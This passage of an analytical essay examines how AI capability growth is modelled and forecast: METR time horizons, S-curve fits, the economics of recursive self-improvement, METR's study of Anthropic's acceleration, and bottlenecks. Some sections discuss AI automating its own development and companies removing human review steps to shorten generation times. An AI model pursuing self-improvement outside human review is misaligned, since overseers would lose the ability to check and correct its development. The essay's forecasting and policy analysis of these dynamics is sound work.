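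Ge and colleagues proved that in a simplified version with k technologies whose S-curves multiply together, the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single technology well before the first inflection point. The growth rate then drops by one step each time a technology levels off, and growth stops after the last one does. This is Kurzweil's cascade with a fixed number of S-curves, so the plateau follows from the assumption that no more will arrive. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

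The table shows the average squared error of each fit, in minutes squared.

| Curve | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two multiplied S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two multiplied flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Two multiplied exponentials | 2,875 |

These numbers are weaker evidence for S-curves than they seem. METR's curve minimizes a different error, and all the scores come from the data used for fitting, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Splines can fit nearly any shape, so their poor score also suggests that the ranking depends heavily on the fitting method.

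The two-part model fared a little better than the single S-curve. Its forecast stayed close to METR's trend of doubling every seven months until about July 2026, when that trend would have reached five or six hours. In the model, base ability then had little room left to grow and reasoning was at its inflection point, so the horizon could at most roughly double again, to about 12 hours, which is less than a third of a working week.

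The miss rules out a ceiling of a few hours, or even 12. It is not evidence against a ceiling of a month or a year, and reasoning may have had more room to improve than the fit implied. Ge and colleagues had called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, which the failure of their own forecast also illustrates.

### What a better statistical model changes

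Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential rise but question the measurements behind it. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption against two alternative models. The first replaces the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all AI systems. The second also estimates a separate difficulty for every task, allows for similarities between related tasks, and gives less weight to repeated attempts that always end the same way.

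The reanalysis compared two alternative models with a version of METR's method that uses the same β for every system. Each test hid a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both alternatives were more accurate than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the three methods give nearly the same results, so the reanalysis does little to change the recent part of METR's graph.

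Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be about equally hard for AI. Raising AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

The second model also directly estimates each system's ability, α, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the model's own horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may have been measuring ability rather than time. They consider a measure of ability valuable, but it means that a horizon of "16 hours" can't be taken entirely literally.

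They also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If a month-long task is hardly harder for AI than a week-long one, the horizon will rise sharply with little real improvement. If it is far harder, the horizon will stall while ability continues to grow. The graph could then look hyperbolic or S-shaped because of the tasks alone.

### How the scale produces the shape

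Even if the relationship between time and difficulty were perfectly regular, the shape of progress would depend on how it is measured. In METR's equation, a steady rise in ability makes the time horizon, 2^(α/β), grow exponentially, while the success rate on tasks of any fixed length follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

The hypothetical system below improves at a constant pace. Its horizon doubles every four months, and its ability index rises five points with each doubling of the horizon. Each doubling of task length halves its odds of success.

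| Year | 50% horizon | Success on four-hour tasks | Ability index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 3% | 100 |
| 1 | 1 hour | 20% | 115 |
| 2 | 8 hours | 67% | 130 |
| 3 | 64 hours | 94% | 145 |
| 4 | 512 hours | 99% | 160 |

The success rate rises by 47 percentage points in the second year but only 5 in the fourth, because the score is approaching its maximum. The horizon is still growing eightfold every year, so someone who follows only the success rate might wrongly conclude that AI progress has stalled. The inflection point in the success rate comes when the horizon passes four hours. On a test made up of half-hour tasks, the same system would have reached its inflection point exactly one year earlier.

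The Epoch Capabilities Index is a real version of the last column. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, using the same family of statistical methods as Nguyen and Fithian. These methods estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Because the index has no outside unit such as hours, it can cover many more kinds of test than METR's suite, but one point on it is hard to interpret.

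Epoch reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, roughly in a straight line. Ramez Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, close to what METR finds. The linear rise in Epoch's scores and the exponential rise in METR's horizon therefore describe much the same progress.

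The line may be getting steeper. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic that covered unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). On the horizon scale, a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew the graph and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data quite well.

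*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" have no clear meaning for AI. They need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, and nobody has one for capability. This is right about capability in general, but it is less of a problem for someone who cares about how many hours long a task AI can complete, for example to predict when it could take over a week-long project.

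Some findings also hold when the scale changes. Stretching the vertical axis can turn an exponential into a straight line and move or remove an inflection point. It can't make a series that has stopped rising rise again, unless the series stopped only because it reached the top of the scale. Whether AI growth passed an inflection point in June 2025 therefore depends on the choice to measure it in minutes. But AI systems have exceeded the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' curve, which would have been a ceiling on any scale.

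### Results on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin discusses several differences that METR had listed: a program can mark every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. Witkin concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong for software, where the time people need for a task predicts well whether AI will succeed at it. In other areas, this relationship can be weak. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation for questions about videos, and a separate study with a similar result for a broad range of paid work.

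For its November update, METR tested models on some work that requires judgment. It asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America relays the explanation that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for mathematics and programming but is hard to do when nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good.

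Naam, a technology writer, has made the most detailed comparison between benchmarks and daily work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents complete tasks for their own staff, from which Naam derives 80% time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend through the Epoch index gives estimates 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon automates AI research, overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

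OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved launching it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

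Part of Naam's gap comes from measuring human task times differently. METR's human times come from people with general skills who are new to the task, and an expert working on familiar code may be up to ten times faster. If that accounted for a factor of ten, the gaps would shrink to about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI. Naam accepts this but thinks the remaining gap is still large.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters even more. Suppose 15% of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as vague instructions or broken tools. An agent must then succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, these failures cut the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only about 30%. Naam's figure for OpenAI already includes an adjustment for such failures, and he reports that uncertainty about its size doesn't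 change his conclusions much. Still, a small error in the adjustment can change the result considerably.

OpenAI's figures can also be used to estimate a 50% horizon. This estimate treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and fits the kind of curve METR uses. The resulting 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is one doubling every five months, only a little slower than on METR's benchmark. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, although this extrapolates to tasks far shorter than those in the shorter group. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones.

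Naam is therefore right that real work lags far behind the benchmarks, but whether it is falling further behind depends largely on how reliably agents must complete tasks. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, OpenAI's agents would complete half of all week-long tasks by about mid-2028. The 80% horizon would take about 18 months to double, and at that pace they would not complete 80% of week-long tasks until the late 2030s. Both dates extrapolate from only seven months of data.

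## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Extending a trend into the 2030s means assuming that whatever drives it will keep working at the same rate. For AI, that rate could rise or fall. Companies now use AI systems to help build better ones, so the loop that Good described may speed up progress. But improvements may become harder to make, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, and progress would then slow unless companies kept adding people and computers.

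### What decides whether the loop speeds up

Economists often describe the contest between these two effects with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. The equation is Moravec's, with r in place of p. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and hyperbolic if r is above 1, while if r is below 1 the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

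The economists add an account of where r comes from. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed that knowledge grows according to

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows for any β above zero.

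AI changes this if it can do research as well as people can. The number of researchers is then the computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Every doubling of efficiency doubles the research staff without a single new chip. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this is the first equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β as long as C stays fixed. Progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers add more to progress than the harder problems take away. If β is larger, an explosion doesn't follow in this model, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines.

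The table shows how much a modest difference in β matters. In every row, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| β | r | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | First ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 14.8 months | 22.4 months | 30 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 9.7 months | 6.4 months | 4.7 years |

In the last row, A reaches infinity after a little over five years.

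Some writers use r for a different quantity. The forum post *the ai explosion might never happen* gives the researcher Tom Davidson's definition, in which r is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. In Jones's equation, with steadily growing effort, this r equals λ/β. The threshold is the same in both versions, since λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but an r of 2 means something different in each.

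Nobody has measured λ and β separately for AI research, but their ratio is easier to estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided both rates are steady. Most of the studies collected in the paper estimate that algorithms improve threefold to tenfold a year, but one finds only 2.5-fold for the initial training of leading models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total computing power of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

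If a third of research effort comes from staff and the rest from computing, effort grows about threefold a year. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, λ/β is about 0.8, which is below the threshold. It is 1 if they improve threefold and about 2 if they improve tenfold. The higher figures fit the argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. But this calculation is rough, and it assumes that AI labour can replace every input to research, including experiments.

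### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Ord's main objection to equations like these is that they let every gain speed up the next instantly. In practice, a new model can't contribute to its successor until someone has designed it, trained it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If A follows the equation dA/dt = A², starting at 1 with time in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each improvement instead takes a year to build, so that A rises by A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, in the fifth year, about 3.3 million. This outpaces every exponential, but A is finite in every year because it is the sum of finitely many improvements, each of finite size.

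A finite-time singularity therefore requires infinitely many trips in a finite time. Ord proves that, in a model with separate steps, this requires the generation times to shrink so quickly that their total is finite, and the gains not to fade so quickly that A has an upper limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink quickly enough, because they add up to two years. The size of each gain matters little, since adding one unit to A each time is sufficient if the trips get shorter quickly enough.

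Suppose each trip doubles A, and the trips take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. A would then reach infinity at 24 months. But if no trip can take less than a month, the fifth trip takes a month instead of about three weeks, and every later trip also takes a month. Growth is exponential from 22.5 months onwards, but it is still fast, because A doubles every month and rises about 4,000-fold over the following year.

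Such a minimum seems very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but improving the way companies train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The quick loops change only a small part of the whole, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

He thinks a plausible explosion would begin with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth would then become faster than exponential as AI took over the work and shortened the generation time. After that it would be exponential again, at machine speed, before leveling off like a logistic curve. Someone who saw only the second phase could easily mistake it for the approach to a singularity.

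A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming. If a capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on forever, it would eventually outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity. An estimate of r over a few years is not enough either, because a singularity depends on what happens at every later level of A. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

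He doesn't conclude that slower forms of growth are safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### How strong the loop is now

So far the model has assumed that AI does all the research. At present AI mostly helps people do it, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, speeds up work on the next one. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A smaller gain would not be enough, because each point that comes from better algorithms effectively makes further progress about 15% harder.

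Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual boost has been about 9% per point since companies launched coding agents. At that rate, the loop would have about 60% of the strength it needs. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the boost has been growing.

A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. In a simple version of the model, if the loop's strength is a fraction s of the threshold and the supply of people and chips keeps growing steadily, progress settles at about 1/(1 − s) times the pace it would have had without AI's help. At 60% of the threshold, progress would be two and a half times as fast. It would stop accelerating once it reached that pace, and would slow down again if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

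Naam thinks the loop is much weaker, and in September 2026 he estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength in the same way, s is 10% to 20%, and AI would eventually make progress at most 25% faster. He points out that OpenAI's agents needed human help with 14% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At Anthropic, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks, but the company's graph shows it completing none autonomously.

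These figures, which come from the companies, are good evidence that full automation hasn't arrived but weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because an assistant that never finishes a task alone can still save its user most of the work.

Naam's argument about large groups of agents bears more directly on the model. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments in which many agents work in parallel. The agents solved many problems faster, but adding more of them helped much less with harder problems, and the gains sometimes seemed to stop altogether. In Jones's equation, this means a low λ. If β were 0.3, for example, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.2 would lower r from 1.3 to 0.9, and the loop would fade instead of speeding up. Naam extends the results to a billion agents, which is a very long extrapolation, and he says there is less experimental data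 than he would like.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI has improved faster in recent years, but that each unit of improvement has required more research spending than the last. They also fit an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This supports a β above zero, but that alone doesn't rule out acceleration, which depends on whether AI adds to research effort faster than the difficulty rises.

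### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November study of Anthropic is the best evidence that the loop is getting stronger. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on models, training methods and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blog thezvi quotes their warning that the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

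METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI itself accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen to only 1.2 times its old level, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

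This corresponds to a loop strength of about 40% under the formula for a loop below the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to roughly 20% to 50%. Naam's estimate fits only the bottom of that range, but even a loop at the top is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. However, the formula assumes that progress has settled at its new pace. If the speed-up from AI is still building, the loop is stronger than these estimates.

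The doubling itself is open to doubt. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI, relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute only partly answers this objection, because companies also use computing power to run experiments and the agents that assist their researchers.

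Staff estimates are much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice as much as they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, it had already criticized the sample size and wording, and noted that people are generally unable to judge such effects. In METR's own 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% also relies on engineers' own reports, so it could easily be too high.

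Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence because of Anthropic's cuts to the public version. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it supplied the data. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that they give it free access to their models.

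METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which is one reason to take the report seriously. A few days before it came out, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to become much stronger, because he thinks AI research is like mathematics. Models went from unreliable addition of four-digit numbers in 2023 to a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 2026. Patel attributes this to persistence, broad knowledge and answers that a computer can check, and he thinks AI research offers the same advantages. An automated researcher would work about ten times as fast as a person and never stop, so he estimates that it would do about 50 times as much each week. (A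 full week has just over four times as many hours as a 40-hour working week, so the product is a little over 40.)

The comparison is persuasive for narrow problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. But testing an idea for training a leading model may take weeks on thousands of chips, whereas a computer can check a formal proof with little computation. Training also has many goals at once. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the website Interconnects, says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't become worse at other things. Agents are good at raising a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together.

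Uneven abilities could produce a short spurt instead of lasting acceleration. Suppose an AI system needs two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they made that one free, total efficiency would only double. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already achieves 50% of the maximum efficiency, so nobody can improve it more than twofold.

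They also describe a loop that speeds up only in "narrow" capabilities. AI might improve faster and faster at the checkable tasks that advance AI research, while its judgment in business, medicine or politics improved at the old rate. AI research would then accelerate without a matching acceleration in the economy.

### Which limits could bind first

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Several balancing feedback loops could still slow the growth. Some are already operating, and others probably won't be important before about 2030.

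The most immediate concern is the computing power needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models. The rest went on experiments and other training that didn't directly end up in a product. More AI researchers would produce more ideas, but the number of chips would still limit how many they could test.

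How much a shortage of computing would slow AI research depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, models research effort as a combination of labour and computing for experiments. Suppose the two are equally important, and labour rises tenfold while computing stays fixed. If they can replace each other fairly well (an elasticity of substitution of 1), research effort rises 3.2-fold and keeps rising as labour increases. If they are poorer substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5), effort rises 1.8-fold and can never more than double. Whitfill and Wu used data on leading AI companies to test which case is closer to the truth, but different versions of their model gave opposite answers.

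Whether r exceeds 1 could depend on how much research relies on experiments. The rough estimates of λ/β, from 0.8 to 2, assumed that all research effort would grow with the efficiency of the software. If experiments account for two-thirds of that effort and their computing power stays fixed, only the remaining third grows. This lowers r to between about 0.3 and 0.7, which is below 1 even if AI does all of the researchers' work.

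Computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, but the electricity it needs will make this pace hard to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, so 3.3-fold growth in computing requires about 2.4 times as much electricity each year. In five years that is more than a 70-fold increase. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 for all purposes, including AI. If AI alone used 1% today, it would need over 70% of the current supply in five years. Growth in computing power will therefore almost certainly slow by the early 2030s, unless efficiency improves much faster or electricity production expands enormously.

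For now, AI companies' revenue is part of a reinforcing loop in which revenue pays for chips, chips improve AI, and better AI brings in more revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in the first months of 2026. This loop adds to the one in software, so the two together could sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone. For example, if the software loop had 60% of the necessary strength, the revenue loop would need to supply only the other 40%.

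80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains why the money loop could become very strong. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would then put trillions of dollars into making more of these chips.

But a chip factory takes years to build, so extra demand at first mostly raises prices. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark summarizes another of Patel's arguments, that computing could become ten or more times as expensive until robots expand its supply. At ten times the price, the same research budget would buy a tenth as much computing. Spending also has a limit, because if AI revenue started at $100 billion a year and kept growing 4.7-fold annually, it would exceed world economic output, about $120 trillion, within five years.

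Data is harder to assess because the shortage affects some skills and not others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AI can write mathematical problems, keep those with verified solutions and train on them. It can also practise in simulated environments, much as Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing itself. Neither method works as well where answers are hard to check. AI may need a new way of learning from few examples before it can improve rapidly at such work.

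People are also part of the loop as long as they choose the goals, judge the results and approve new models. This could explain how staff can feel 12 times as productive while the company moves only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55% of the necessary work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together takes half as long. Even infinitely fast AI would then make the company only 2.2 times as fast, until AI took over some of the remaining 45%.

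Companies have a strong reason to remove this limit, since each step they hand over to AI shortens the generation time. Ball worries that fear of self-improving AI will lead to harmful restrictions, but supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. Such a law could set the minimum generation time that Ord's analysis depends on. If people had to review every new model for a month before it could help build the next one, each generation would take at least a month.

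## How the choice of curve changes judgement

A limit on AI progress prevents trouble only if it takes effect before the trouble starts. Suppose trouble begins when some quantity reaches 100 times its present level. For AI systems that can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, that would mean completing tasks that take about two years.

The table shows how long this takes under eight curves. They all start at the same growth rate, to within 2%, so nobody could tell them apart by today's growth rate alone. A doubling period is the time the exponential takes to double. The last column assumes a doubling period of four months, which is roughly how long METR's time horizons take to double. For the curves without a ceiling, p is the power in Moravec's rule.

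| Curve | Doubling periods to reach 100 | Time at four months each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ceiling, p = 2 (hyperbolic) | 1.4 | 6 months |
| No ceiling, p = 1.3 | 3.6 | 14 months |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 6.6 | 27 months |
| S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | 6.8 | 27 months |
| S-curve, ceiling 200 | 7.6 | 31 months |
| S-curve, ceiling 110 | 10.1 | 40 months |
| No ceiling, p = 0.7 | 14.3 | 57 months |
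| S-curve, ceiling 50 | never | never |

Replacing the exponential with an S-curve whose ceiling is 1,000 delays the trouble by less than three weeks, and a ceiling of 200 delays it by four months. Only a ceiling just above the threshold of 100 delays it much longer, and only a ceiling below the threshold prevents it. All growth must end somewhere, but that is also true of the S-curves in the table that cross the threshold, so it isn't a reason for calm. Critics and believers therefore have to argue about whether the ceiling is below 100.

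The date depends more on whether the percentage growth rate rises or falls along the way than on whether growth has a ceiling. With p at 0.7 there is no ceiling, but the trouble arrives later than under an S-curve that stops at 110. With p at 2 it arrives in six months. Hyperbolic growth can't continue for long, but as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may still cover a very large range of capabilities.

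### How people misjudge exponential growth

A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, but most people would guess that it is further away than that. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment on this kind of error. They showed people an index that rose over five years through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value five years later intuitively. The correct answer is 22,026, and ninety per cent of the participants gave less than half that.

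Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarize the answers with a formula in which people continue the series exponentially but use only part of the exponent. For most participants that part was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. The index grew 2.7-fold a year, and someone who uses a fifth of the exponent continues it at about 1.2-fold. That leads to an answer of about 400. (The formula has a second factor, for how willing a person is to name large numbers, which raises some answers.)

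A low answer might be sensible if people expected the growth to level off. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers tried to rule this out by telling 128 psychology students in Leiden to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited". The students still answered far too low. Those who saw seven points on the same stretch of the curve did worse than those who saw three, giving answers about a third as high. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the points are closer together.

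People judge exponential change much better when the quantity falls than when it rises. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht declining series, the typical student's estimates reflected more than half of the exponent, and the best quarter answered correctly. Forecasters might therefore do better to describe AI progress by the falling cost of a given task than by a rising score.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and treats it as a case of experienced researchers underestimating exponential growth themselves. The two later experiments collected their own data, though Wagenaar worked on all three. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, so the difficulty isn't in extrapolation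 itself.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the bias on something people cared about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first study, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

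In the second study, half of the participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses curved upwards more, and they supported social distancing more strongly than the others. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. Those who had to forecast in five three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered at once, and also supported distancing more.

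The benefit of working in steps seems to contradict the earlier research, in which going year by year made no difference. The likely reason is that the earlier participants had to infer the growth factor from the data, and so repeated the same wrong factor at every step. Lammers and colleagues supplied the factor, so their participants only had to double a number five times.

These experiments test arithmetic, but correct arithmetic can still produce a bad forecast. If cases double every three days, they increase 32-fold in 15 days. Confirmed American cases rose only about eightfold in the 15 days from 24 March 2020. Someone who underestimated the 32-fold increase by a factor of four would have predicted the actual rise, partly because states had closed schools and businesses, a response that the correct calculation would have supported. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and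 Sele (2021) acknowledge that most or all such processes have a limited carrying capacity, so a logistic model may suit the long run better. The bias is a reason to distrust a feeling that trouble is far away, but it doesn't show that the trend will continue.

### Whether AI resembles early COVID-19

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the debate about AI reminded him of the first weeks of the pandemic. Politicians and journalists had treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility long after the growth of COVID-19 made it obvious. He thought people were making the same mistake when they saw an AI system fail at a task and concluded that AI would not do it soon, or ever. Extending METR's trend, he expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour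 tasks half the time, which supported his forecast.

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* relays a similar comparison by the philosopher Will MacAskill. In early 2020, news reports said it was too soon for alarm because the coronavirus had infected only 300 people outside China. People who extrapolated the growth expected it to infect millions, since 300 cases grow to a million in fewer than twelve doublings.

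The analogy holds only for the people watching, who look at the low present level instead of the growth rate. An epidemic at 1% of a dangerous level will reach that level in 20 days if it doubles every three days. A capability at 1% of a dangerous level will take 27 months if it doubles every four months. That leaves much more time to respond, but writing a law or retraining a workforce also takes much longer than closing a school.

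AI and epidemics differ more in how they grow. The most important question in the threshold calculation is whether the ceiling is above the danger level. Epidemiologists know how a virus spreads, and in 2020 the ceiling was clearly far above the level at which hospitals would fill up, at least if nobody changed their behaviour. Nobody knows whether AI's ceiling is above or below the danger level, because its growth depends on investment and on ideas that researchers haven't had yet.

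A unit of AI capability also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere, whereas one infection roughly does. *The latest AI scaling graph*, published on Marcus's blog in 2025, praises most of METR's technical report but mocks the forecasts people drew from it. One forecast was that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks that take over an hour. That now looks premature but not absurd, since OpenAI's figures imply that its agents completed about half of two-hour research tasks by October 2026. However, research tasks at an AI company are not the messiest that people do.

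The analogy also benefits from hindsight, because a writer who wants an example of people ignoring an exponential will naturally choose the epidemic that became a pandemic. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 and then died out after about 8,000 cases, and the Ebola projection for Liberia was 28 times too high.

### The burden of proof and Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that people who expect AI progress to level off have to explain why it would do so before reaching a dangerous level. Besides the solar scenarios and Ge and colleagues' early ceiling, he cites the United Nations, which kept forecasting that the decline in some countries' birth rates was about to slow. Birth rates must stop falling eventually, but that need not happen when forecasters start to feel that the decline has gone too far.

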